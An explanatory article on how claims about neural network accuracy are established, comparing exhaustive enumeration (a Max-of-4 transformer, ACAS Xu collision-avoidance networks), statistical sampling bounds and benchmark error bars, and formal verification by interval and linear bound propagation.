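# Worst-case, average-case and sampled guarantees about neural network accuracy

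## Average, worst-case and rare-failure claims, and what checking every input settles

A neural network computes an output from an input through a long series of arithmetic operations on stored numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs are mostly right on a set of examples. People who rely on the trained network want to know how well it will do on inputs that were not among those examples.

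Asking how accurate a neural network is can mean asking how often it is right, whether it is ever wrong, or how likely it is to make a particular serious mistake. If there are few possible inputs, a computer can run the network on all of them. If there are many, testers can try a random sample, or mathematicians can try to prove a statement about accuracy from the weights. These methods take very different amounts of work, and one may answer a question that another leaves open.

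### Three claims about a network

Any claim about how often a network is right presupposes an input distribution, the rule that says how likely each input is. The simplest is the uniform distribution, under which all inputs in a set are equally likely. Average accuracy is then the probability that the network is right on an input from the distribution. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the general form of such a claim as

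E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b,

where t is an input, l its correct label, M the network, f a score, and E the average over the input distribution. The number b is a lower bound on that average. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the accuracy. Other scores fit the same template, such as log-loss, which depends on how much probability the network assigned to the right answer.

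An average-accuracy figure is meaningful only for a specified distribution of inputs. Suppose a network adds two digits correctly when the first digit is even and incorrectly when it is odd. With the same weights, its average accuracy is 50% if all pairs of digits are equally likely and 100% if the first digit is always even.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a stated set and does not involve probabilities. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) gives the usual form: for all x, if x satisfies a condition P, then the network's output on x satisfies a condition R. A single input that satisfies P but produces an output that violates R makes the guarantee false, however unlikely that input is.

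The third kind of claim concerns failures that are possible but very unlikely. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where M is a network, x is an input drawn from a distribution D, and C is a yes-or-no property of the output. If C picks out a specified bad output and this probability is very small, it is the rare-failure probability. In the paper's experiments, C equals 1 when a small language model chooses a given token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one, and the selected tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

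This quantity needs separate treatment because training usually minimizes average loss. An input that turns up once in a hundred million examples contributes almost nothing to that average, so a network can fail badly on it and still have a low average loss. Wu and Hilton point out that such inputs can become much more common when the distribution shifts, especially when an adversary causes the shift, as with "jailbreak" prompts that make language models misbehave. Scale has a similar effect without an adversary, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also argues. A failure with probability 10⁻⁷ per input will occur once a day on average in a service that handles ten million inputs a day.

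A worst-case guarantee that the network is right on every input in a set implies 100% average accuracy, and zero probability of every kind of error, for every distribution confined to that set. A guarantee that average accuracy is at least b implies only that all errors together have probability at most 1 − b, and so does any single kind of error. A bound of 99.9% therefore shows that a given failure has probability at most one in a thousand, which is too weak for someone concerned about failures with a probability of one in ten million.

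### What a claim states and how firmly it holds

An accuracy claim states a quantity and rests on some kind of evidence, and people easily confuse the two. A formal proof, meaning a deductive argument that usually includes a long computation on the weights, might show that a network is at least 95% accurate. That claim is certain, though the true accuracy may be far higher. A random sample might support the claim that a network is "at least 99.9% accurate, with 95% confidence". This bound is higher but less certain. The 99.9% is a share of inputs, while the 95% describes the sampling procedure, which gives a false bound at most 5% of the time.

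A tester who raises the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% has a firmer claim about average accuracy, but still no claim about every input. Even a proof that accuracy is at least 95% allows errors on up to one input in twenty. Researchers also deduce estimates from a network's weights without a proof or a stated confidence level. These estimates may be accurate, but the method does not guarantee this for a particular network.

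### A network with 16,777,216 inputs

For most networks nobody knows the true average accuracy, so a bound on it can't be compared with the exact value. The true average is known for small networks that Gross and colleagues trained to output the largest of K integers, a task they call Max-of-K. They studied K = 4 most closely. In that case an input is a sequence of four integers from 0 to 63, repeats allowed, and the input distribution makes all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences equally likely.

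The network is a small transformer, the design behind current language models. Full transformers stack many layers and add further blocks of computation between them, but this one has a single layer with attention only, and its matrices contain 8,320 weights in total. The network represents each integer, or token, as a list of 32 numbers and adds another list of 32 for its position in the sequence. A single attention head then calculates how much weight the last position should give to each of the four positions. These weights are positive and add up to one, and the head mixes information from the four positions in those proportions. A final matrix turns the mixture, together with the last position's original numbers, into 64 scores, one for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

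Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. Training each copy used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences, and took under an hour on one ordinary processor. Mean accuracy over the whole input set was 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 across copies.

A mean accuracy of 99.92% still leaves an average of about 13,400 of the 16,777,216 sequences wrong. A copy one standard deviation below the mean gets about 38,600 wrong. The standard deviation is nearly twice the gap between the mean and a perfect score. Since no copy can score above 100%, the copies must be unevenly distributed, with some doing a good deal worse than the mean suggests.

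### Running the network on everything

The exact figure for each copy comes from exhaustive enumeration, which Gross and colleagues call the brute-force proof. The program runs the network on each of the 16,777,216 sequences, counts how often the output matches the largest integer in the sequence, and divides that count by the number of sequences. The theorem states that average accuracy is at least the number the program returns. Its proof takes one line because the two quantities are equal by definition, so the length of the argument comes entirely from the computation.

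One run over every input in the set answers all the questions in the previous sections for those inputs. It gives the exact average accuracy, which is also the tightest possible lower bound. It shows whether the worst-case claim "right on every sequence" is true, and if it is false, the program can print every counterexample. The run also gives the exact probability of a rare failure. For example, if the failure is answering 0 for a sequence that contains a 63, its probability under the uniform distribution is the number of such cases divided by 16,777,216. Each sequence has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so any failure that is possible is at least that likely.

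Once the network has been run on every sequence in the set, the record of right and wrong answers can be used to compute its accuracy under any distribution over those sequences. That accuracy is the total probability of the sequences the network got right, so no new run is needed. If an adversary can choose the distribution, a single failure is enough to bring average accuracy down to 0%, because the adversary can put all the probability on that sequence. A worst-case guarantee of correctness is therefore equivalent to 100% average accuracy under every distribution on the set.

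On a finite set of inputs, a high enough average accuracy guarantees that the network is correct on every input. If a network fails on m of N equally likely inputs, its accuracy is 1 − m/N. A proof that accuracy exceeds 1 − 1/N therefore shows that m is less than 1, and since m is a whole number it must be 0. For Max-of-4 this threshold is about 0.99999994. If the inputs are not equally likely, the probability of the least likely one replaces 1/N, which makes the threshold stricter. An average copy makes 13,400 errors, so its error rate under the uniform distribution is more than ten thousand times 1/N. For most practical purposes, then, the average and the worst case remain separate questions even for Max-of-4.

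### How the cost grows

Checking every input means running the network on vᵏ sequences, where v is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and k is the sequence length, so each further token multiplies the number of sequences by v. Gross and colleagues give the total computation as of order vᵏ⁺¹kd, where d is the width of the network. They also estimate it in floating-point operations (FLOPs) for the longer versions of the task. The accuracy figures are means over the trained copies.

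| Task | Number of inputs | FLOPs to enumerate | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-of-4, integers 0–63 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 (exact) |
| Max-of-5, integers 0–63 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2⁵⁴ | 0.9990 (from samples) |
| Max-of-10, integers 0–63 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2⁸⁶ | 0.9988 (from samples) |
| Max-of-10, integers 0–127 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2⁹⁶ | 0.9972 (from samples) |
| Max-of-20, integers 0–63 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 0.995 (from samples) |

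The researchers ran the full enumeration only for the first row. For the other rows, they estimated accuracy from weighted random samples, and the FLOP figure is what a full enumeration would need. These figures are a better guide to how the computation grows than to how long it takes. For Max-of-4, the formula without its constant factor gives 2³⁷, about a thousandth of the table's 2⁴⁷.

The researchers chose K = 4 because it was the longest sequence length for which they could feasibly check every input. More hardware would raise this limit only slightly. At ten trillion FLOPs a second, checking one copy of the Max-of-5 network takes about half an hour. Each additional integer multiplies the time by 64, so Max-of-6 would take more than a day, Max-of-7 nearly three months and Max-of-8 about fifteen years. Gross and colleagues estimate that Max-of-20 would take about 2⁷⁰ times the compute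 used to train GPT-3.

Language models reach the limit of checking every input sooner because their vocabularies are larger. The small models that Wu and Hilton used have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives 2.3 billion possible two-token inputs. That is fewer than the 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs they ran for each model and distribution to obtain reference probabilities. But there are about 10¹⁴ possible three-token inputs.

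### Which networks are small enough

Whether every input can be checked depends mostly on how many distinct inputs there are. The number of weights matters much less, since a bigger network only makes each run slower. Exhaustive checking is therefore possible for some useful networks with few inputs, and the best-known example is aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, chooses among five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". The advice originally came from a two-gigabyte table, which was too large for flight hardware, so researchers compressed it into 45 small networks that take 2.4 megabytes in all.

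The inputs to these networks are physical measurements, which vary continuously. Jia and Rinard quantised them by placing a step in front of the network that rounds every measurement to the nearest value on a fixed grid. The grid has 32 distances, 41 directions to the other aircraft, 41 headings and 4 speeds for each of the two aircraft, which makes 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. The network receives no other inputs in flight, so checking every point on the grid covers every measurement the sensors could report within the grid's range.

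They ran this on two networks of their own, trained on tables from an open-source version of the system. Enumerating the whole grid on a single processor core took 0.384 seconds for the smaller network and 0.866 seconds for the larger. ReluVal, a verifier that reasons about a network's internal computation, took 0.622 seconds on the smaller network and 171 seconds on the larger to check one safety property, with several cores available. Such verifiers address an NP-complete problem, so in practice their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Enumeration time grows only as fast as the time for a single run of the network.

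The comparison slightly favors enumeration, because the two methods check different things. ReluVal checks the network on continuous inputs, while the grid check covers the network with the rounding step included. Jia and Rinard rely on earlier simulations to judge whether the rounding is acceptable for flying. Their results also show how average-case and worst-case claims can differ. The larger network recommends the same action as the original table on 98.54% of grid points and a different action on about 12,600. It can still satisfy a worst-case safety property wherever that property applies, because a property about nearby intruders covers only a few grid points (60 in the one they tested) and requires less than full agreement with the table.

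Enumeration also accounts for rounding. Computers do arithmetic with rounded numbers, and verifiers that ignore the rounding have sometimes returned wrong results. Running every input through the exact program that will fly the aircraft avoids this problem. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems concern real numbers while their computations use floating-point numbers, and they leave connecting the two to future work. If an enumerated network moves to different hardware, different rounding may reverse the order of two nearly tied scores, and the old results would then no longer describe the new system exactly.

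Some hardware designers enumerate the inputs to each part of a network instead of the inputs to the whole. In *LogicNets* (2020), each unit takes an input of only a few bits. A unit with X input bits has 2ˣ possible inputs, so the software can try them all, record the outputs and replace the unit with the resulting truth table without changing its behaviour. A 6-bit unit needs 64 entries; a 20-bit unit needs 1,048,576, as *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks* (2020) notes in describing the software for this step. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) describes a broader family of networks built directly from such lookup tables for devices with very little power. Enumerating the parts shows that the circuit computes the same function as the trained network, but not that the function is accurate, because the network as a whole may still have far too many possible inputs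 to list.

### Infinitely many inputs

A program can check every member of some infinite sets. *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007), a post by the computer scientist Martín Escardó on the blog Mathematics and Computation, presents programs that search the set of all infinite sequences of binary digits in finite time. The first of these programs goes back to Ulrich Berger in 1990.

A test that always stops and answers yes or no about an endless binary sequence can read only finitely many digits before stopping. Because the set of these sequences is compact, a topological property, there is a single depth n such that the test never needs to read past the nth digit of any sequence. Checking the 2ⁿ possible beginnings therefore covers every sequence. The whole numbers are not compact, and however far a search through them has gone, a later number may be an exception.

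The running time depends on how far into the input the functions read and on the search algorithm. Escardó's simplest program took a minute to distinguish a function that reads digit 10 from one that reads digit 20. A later version took under a hundredth of a second to compare functions that read digits 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁰⁰, because it constructs only the digits that the functions use.

Gross and colleagues apply the idea to accuracy. They argue that a program can compute the exact average even on an infinite input space, provided that the space is compact and the input distribution is computable, because integrals of computable functions are computable. Computable functions on the real numbers are continuous, whereas a right-or-wrong score jumps wherever two answers tie. The argument therefore covers a continuous score such as log-loss directly, but for accuracy it needs an extra condition, for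 instance that ties have probability zero. Large networks still have too many inputs to check, even though the number is finite on ordinary hardware. A single 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and two have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

### What a complete list leaves open

The first limit of checking every input is that the results cover only the inputs in the set. This is harmless for Max-of-4, because the network has no representation for the integer 64 or for a fifth position. It matters more for the aircraft networks, where Jia and Rinard tested only one of the published safety properties because the others concern situations outside their table. One of those properties applies to an aircraft at a speed of at least 1,145, but their grid stops at 200, so none of the 860,672 results applies to that aircraft. When the inputs met in use fall outside the set or follow a different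 distribution, a separate argument has to connect them to the results.

Enumeration also requires a known correct answer for every input. A one-line program can find the largest of four integers, and the collision-avoidance networks can be checked against a table, but no such reference exists for most things people ask of a language model. Each result applies to only one set of weights, so the 151 copies of Max-of-4 needed 151 enumerations, and any further training would require another.

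A complete list of errors does not explain them. Enumeration treats the Max-of-4 network as a table with 64 scores for each of 16,777,216 sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers, although 8,320 weights generate all of them. Gross and colleagues inspected the weights and found that the attention head attends more to larger integers and copies whatever it attends to, and that the copying is unreliable for integers below about 7. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such integers, about 0.014% of the total (the paper prints 0.012%). Even if a typical trained copy of the network failed on all of them, they would account for less than a fifth of its 13,400 errors.

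The remaining errors must have another source, and near-ties are a plausible one. The head gives an integer only about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, so in a sequence such as 41, 41, 41, 42 the three smaller integers together draw almost as much attention as the maximum. Sorting the list of errors would show whether this guess is right, but no one could have inferred the mechanism from the list alone. Understanding the mechanism can also shorten the proof of an accuracy bound and, unlike an enumeration, may carry over to longer sequences.

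For a fixed set of inputs and a fixed distribution, the three methods bear on the three claims as follows.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-case guarantee | Rare-failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enumeration | Exact value | Settled either way, with every counterexample | Exact value, however small |
| Random sampling | Lower bound at a stated confidence, such as 95% | One failure refutes it; a clean sample does not establish it | Upper bound at a stated confidence, with little information far below one over the sample size |
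| Formal proof | Certain lower bound, which may be tight or nearly empty | Certain for the inputs that the proof covers one by one; open for the rest | Certain upper bound, often much too high |

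## The case for random sampling

Running a Max-of-20 network on about 18,000 random sequences gives its average accuracy to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, even though nobody can run it on all 1.3 × 10³⁶ possible sequences. The same number of samples is enough for a network with a trillion weights, and the tester doesn't need to know how either network works. This is possible because average accuracy is the mean of results that anyone can measure one input at a time, and statisticians understand the error of a sample mean very well.

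### Hoeffding's inequality

The tester draws n inputs independently from the input distribution, runs the network on each, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Write p for the network's true average accuracy and p̂ for the share of right answers in the sample. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the two can be far apart:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

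MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general version, for independent quantities that each stay within a fixed range.

By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity with mean m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. The proof applies this to exp(λ(S − np)), where S is the number of right answers and λ is a positive number chosen later. Because the draws are independent, the mean of this exponential is a product of n means, one per draw. Since every score lies between 0 and 1, each of these means is at most exp(λ²/8). So the probability that S exceeds its expected value by nε or more is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). Setting λ = 4ε minimizes this bound, giving exp(−2nε²). The same argument bounds the probability that S falls short by nε or more, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

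To keep the chance of a bad sample at or below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 18,445 samples are enough, since ln(40)/0.0002 ≈ 18,444.4. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ from 5% to one in a million takes only about four times as many samples, 72,544. But reducing the margin ε from one percentage point to a tenth of a point multiplies the sample by 100, to 1.84 million.

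The number of errors in n independent draws follows the binomial distribution, which depends only on n and the error rate (Hsu 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*). The size of the network and the number of possible inputs don't affect it. Two networks that are both wrong on 1% of their inputs therefore have the same distribution of error counts in samples of the same size, even if one has 16 million possible inputs and the other 10³⁶.

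### The exact bound for Max-of-4

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every value of p, including 50%, where scores vary most, so its bound is looser than necessary for a very accurate network. The exact binomial bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, uses the number of errors observed.

Suppose a tester runs one Max-of-4 network on 10,000 random sequences and counts 8 errors, which is what to expect from a copy with the mean accuracy of 99.92%. For each candidate error rate q, the tester calculates the probability of seeing 8 errors or fewer. If q were 1%, the expected number of errors would be 100, and a sample with only 8 would be wildly improbable, so the tester rules that value out. The upper bound is the largest q for which the probability is still at least 5%, which means solving

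Σ C(10,000, j) qʲ (1 − q)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05, with j running from 0 to 8.

The solution is about 0.00144, so the network's accuracy is at least about 99.86% at one-sided 95% confidence. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives a lower bound of only 98.7% from the same sample.

Hoeffding's method and the exact calculation differ less when errors are common. In a case from Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005), with 38 errors in 100 examples, Hoeffding's method puts the error rate between 26% and 50%, and the exact calculation puts it between 30% and 47%.

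### What 95% confidence means

The network's accuracy is a fixed number, so the statement "at least 99.86%" is either true or false. The 95% describes the procedure, which gives a true bound for at least 95% of the samples the tester might have drawn, whatever the true accuracy.

We can check this on Max-of-4, where enumeration gives the true accuracy. For a copy whose accuracy is exactly 99.92%, a sample with 4 errors yields a bound of about 99.91%, which is true. A sample with 3 errors yields about 99.922%, which is false, and samples with fewer errors yield bounds that are further off. So the procedure fails for this copy when 10,000 draws contain three errors or fewer, which happens about 4.2% of the time. The rate is below 5% because error counts are whole numbers, so no cutoff gives exactly 5%.

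The 95% describes how reliable the sampling procedure is, not the probability that this particular bound is correct. If enumeration later puts the accuracy of the tested copy at 99.8%, the bound of 99.86% was one of the false bounds the procedure sometimes produces. A probability for this one network requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an assumption about how plausible each accuracy is and then updates it on the sample. The answer depends on that starting assumption.

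### A theorem about the procedure

A confidence bound from sampling has a proof behind it, though people often contrast sampling with proof. Langford states as a theorem that, for every distribution, classifier and δ, the true error rate is at most the exact binomial bound with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set. The proofs by Gross and colleagues similarly show that, for every network of the given design, the number their program computes is at most the true accuracy. Both methods combine a short general argument with a long computation on one network.

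The Gross theorem and a run of the program together prove that the network is at least 95% accurate, whereas Langford's theorem and a sample do not, since the sample may be one of the misleading ones. An advocate of sampling can reply that more samples make the remaining doubt as small as anyone likes. For a margin of one point, about 107,000 samples reduce it to one in a billion, and at that level a bug in the software that checks a proof is probably the greater worry. This reply seems right for average accuracy, but only if the conditions of Langford's theorem hold.

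### The conditions

Langford's theorem assumes almost nothing about the task. The labels may even be noisy, so that the same input has different correct answers on different occasions. But the theorem requires independent draws, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in the model. One of the tutorial's examples is a rain forecaster tested on 100 days. Days far apart are close to independent, but 100 consecutive days contain far less information because wet days come in runs.

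The draws must also come from the distribution that the claim is about. For Max-of-4 this is easy, since a program can pick four integers at random. In other cases nobody can write the distribution down. The theorem does not need a formula for the distribution, but the tester must be able to sample from it, and a convenient collection of examples may not be a sample from that distribution.

Finally, the network must be fixed before anyone draws the sample. Langford describes a game in which a "Learner" commits to a classifier before a "Verifier" draws the examples. The sample may still overlap with the training data. Each Max-of-4 copy trained on a small share of the possible sequences, and a fresh uniform sample will include some of them. This does no harm, because they appear in the sample as often, on average, as they do in the distribution. Computing the bound from the training sequences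 themselves, however, would be a mistake.

### Using the same test set again

Testing several networks on one sample takes few extra sequences if all the networks are fixed in advance. To keep the total chance of any false bound at 5%, the tester divides δ by the number of networks, so the required sample size grows only logarithmically with that number. A single sample of 43,531 sequences would give the accuracy of all 151 copies of Max-of-4 to within one percentage point.

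The guarantee from random sampling can fail when someone uses a score to decide what to test next on the same questions. For example, if the correct answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions came from coin flips, no one could do better than 50% on new ones. An analyst submits 1,000 random answer sheets, reverses all the answers on each sheet that scored below half, and then takes a majority vote across the sheets. Each adjusted sheet is right about 50.4% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 60%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 1.4 points for 10,000 questions. That margin was valid for each original sheet, but it does not apply to the final answers because they depend on the test set.

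In adaptive data analysis, an analyst chooses each hypothesis after seeing earlier results from the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, pointed out that standard theory assumes an analyst chooses every hypothesis before gathering the data, which people seldom do. They proved that an analyst who chooses each average after seeing earlier answers can still estimate a number of averages exponential in the sample size. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improved the bounds on how much data this takes, and cites earlier proofs of inherent statistical and computational barriers to preventing false discovery in this setting.

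The practical remedies differ in how much they restrict the analyst. Pre-registration requires a complete plan in advance, and *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) considers this too restrictive for most modern data analysis. Hardt and colleagues proposed letting analysts query the test set only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers barely change if any single example changes. The answers then reveal little about individual examples, so an analyst can't fit the test set closely. The number of safe queries grows roughly as the square of the number of test examples. Hardt and Avrim Blum designed a variant for competition leaderboards, the Ladder algorithm. A cruder method is to keep a second test set and use it once.

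*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested whether these problems had occurred in practice. After researchers had tuned models on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 image-recognition benchmarks for about a decade, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could not explain this drop, because with 10,000 images the exact 95% interval extends at most about one point either way.

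The pattern of results counts against overfitting to the old test sets as the explanation for the lower accuracy on new images. If later models had overfit, their lead over earlier models should have shrunk on the new images, but it grew. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

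*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reached a similar conclusion from over one hundred Kaggle competitions. In each one, participants repeatedly received scores on one test set, and the organisers used another only once, for the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. People trying to build good classifiers apparently exploit a test set much less than the analyst with the answer sheets does. This is reassuring about past benchmarks, but it is an observation and doesn't provide a guarantee as Hoeffding's inequality does.

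### Error bars in language-model evaluations

Researchers usually measure language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and report the percentage correct. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) observed that these reports still mostly lacked error bars and usually printed the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was more than noise. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of possible questions. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary from one random set of questions to the next, is then √(s(1 − s)/n) for a score s on n right-or-wrong questions. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

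The super-population is an assumption. With Max-of-4, a program actually draws the inputs, whereas a benchmark contains whatever questions its creators wrote or collected. An interval around a benchmark score therefore describes accuracy on other questions of the same kind, and nobody has defined exactly what that kind is.

Even if the supposition holds, the questions in many benchmarks are not independent. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong. Miller adapts a method from the social sciences that adds up the correlations within each group of related questions, and applies it to results from Anthropic's models. The last column of the table shows how many independent questions would give the same information,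 calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

Language models add another source of noise because they usually choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently each time. Asking every question several times and averaging reduces this noise but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking four times halves the variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

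Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, may not reduce the variance. In the same kind of example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong. The variance is then as large as with a single random answer per question, and asking each question repeatedly no longer reduces it.

To compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends analyzing the difference between their scores on each question, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. In an invented example, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics questions. The standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point if the scores are treated separately and 0.7 if they are paired by question. Pairing makes the lead statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points.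 On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 problems, the other model leads by 3.1 points, but the interval includes zero.

Miller's intervals use the normal approximation, which Langford had warned against for classifiers with few errors. A model that solves all 164 HumanEval problems gets a standard error of zero, as though its true score were certainly 100%. The exact binomial bound and the Wilson interval, an approximation that is more accurate near 0% and 100%, both avoid this.

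Recent benchmark papers use the Wilson interval. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of logic puzzles, omits error bars from its main figure for legibility and gives 90% Wilson intervals in an appendix. Each repetition of the experiment would produce a new interval, and about 90% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy. The paper slightly misstates this by saying that the one interval it computed would contain the true accuracy in 90% of repetitions. *MLAIRE* (2026), which evaluates multilingual search systems, warns that translations of one query are not independent and, for two of its three datasets, advises against strictly ranking systems whose scores differ by only a few points.

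Checklists and software now encourage such reporting. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a submission checklist on which researchers state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they computed them and what they assumed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements Miller's methods with statistical routines that are all decades old. According to its paper, a model's scores on two test runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The paper also attributes Miller's threefold increase in standard errors to repeated sampling of the same item, but in Miller's data the increase comes from different questions about a shared passage.

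None of these corrections helps if a benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. Recht and colleagues describe training on the test set as the extreme case of adapting to it. Suppose a model would answer 70% of new questions correctly, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a 1,000-question benchmark. It will score about 76%, with a 95% interval from roughly 73% to 79%, which excludes the true 70%. A larger benchmark with the same share of leaked questions would only narrow the interval around 76%.

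The direct remedy is to write new questions after training ends, though this is expensive and the questions stay new only until someone publishes them. Dynamic benchmarks alternate between training models and collecting questions the models fail on. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. Dynamic benchmarks also give up random sampling, because people select questions that current models fail on, so the results can't provide a confidence bound on average accuracy over ordinary questions.

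## The case for formal proof

A random sample can show how often a network is right, but some claims concern every input in a set. When the set is too large to check one by one, certainty about such a claim requires deducing it from the weights.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that AI systems should meet standards at least as strict because they will plausibly soon be at least as safety-critical. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence that a system is safe.

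This argument bears on how strong the evidence should be, but it doesn't establish that the evidence must be a proof, because a large sample can also justify high confidence in an average. The need for a proof comes from the kind of claim. An average over a fixed distribution is the wrong thing to measure if one bad output could do serious harm or if an adversary can choose the inputs.

Gross and colleagues also require the proofs to be short. They say most earlier work verifies how networks behave in small regions around particular inputs, or bounds the accuracy that a training procedure will tend to produce. They wanted to bound the accuracy of one specific trained network over all its inputs, with far less computation than running it on each of them.

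### Interval bounds on a tiny network

The simplest proofs about networks use intervals. Take the network

y = 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x),

where relu(z), the rectified linear unit, is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and x can be any number from −1 to 1. Since relu(x) + relu(−x) is the absolute value of x, the output is 1 − |x|, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Without using this identity, a program can bound y by starting from the interval for x and computing an interval for the result of each operation in turn. Both relu(x) and relu(−x) lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting both from 1 gives at least 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which proves that y lies in [−1, 1].

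This range is sound, meaning that it contains every value y can take, but it is loose, because y never falls below 0. For y to reach −1, relu(x) and relu(−x) would both have to be 1, but the first happens only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. The calculation took the worst value of each term separately, although both depend on the same x. This keeps the proof valid but weakens the bound. The interval method would fail to prove that y always stays above −0.5, even though this is true, so its failure would not be evidence against the network.

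Splitting the input range at x = 0 gives the true range of y, which is [0, 1]. For x between 0 and 1, relu(−x) is 0 and relu(x) lies between 0 and 1, so y lies in [0, 1]. The same holds for x between −1 and 0, with the two terms exchanged.

Branch-and-bound repeats this step as often as necessary. It bounds the output over a region and, if the bound doesn't prove the claim, splits the region and bounds each part. It also tries actual inputs in case the claim is false. For the false claim that y is always above 0.1, the two halves give a lower bound of 0, which neither proves nor refutes the claim, but running the network at x = 1 gives y = 0 and refutes it. A split can divide the input range or separate the cases where one relu is on (its input is positive) or off. Splitting on every relu leaves a linear function in each case, and the exact minimum of a linear function over a box is easy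 to compute.

A program can get tighter bounds, and so need fewer splits, by enclosing each relu between two straight lines in x instead of in a fixed interval. On [−1, 1], relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These lines add up to 1, so y is at least 0, and the proof needs no split. For the upper end, any line αx with α between 0 and 1 lies below relu(x), and any line −βx with β between 0 and 1 lies below relu(−x), so y is at most 1 + (β − α)x. Equal slopes give the true maximum of 1, while α = 1 and β = 0 give a looser bound of 2. Passing such lines through all the layers is called linear bound propagation, and current verifiers use gradient ascent to find good slopes.

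### Every input near a given one

The most common use of these methods is to prove local robustness. The tester picks an input with a known label, such as a photograph of a truck, and a distance ε. The claim to be proved is that the network assigns the label "truck" to every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original. A verifier tries to prove that the score for "truck" minus the score for each other label stays positive over this whole region.

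An image in the CIFAR-10 benchmark consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. If every number may change by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, possible images. That is far too many to test individually, but a proof covers all of them.

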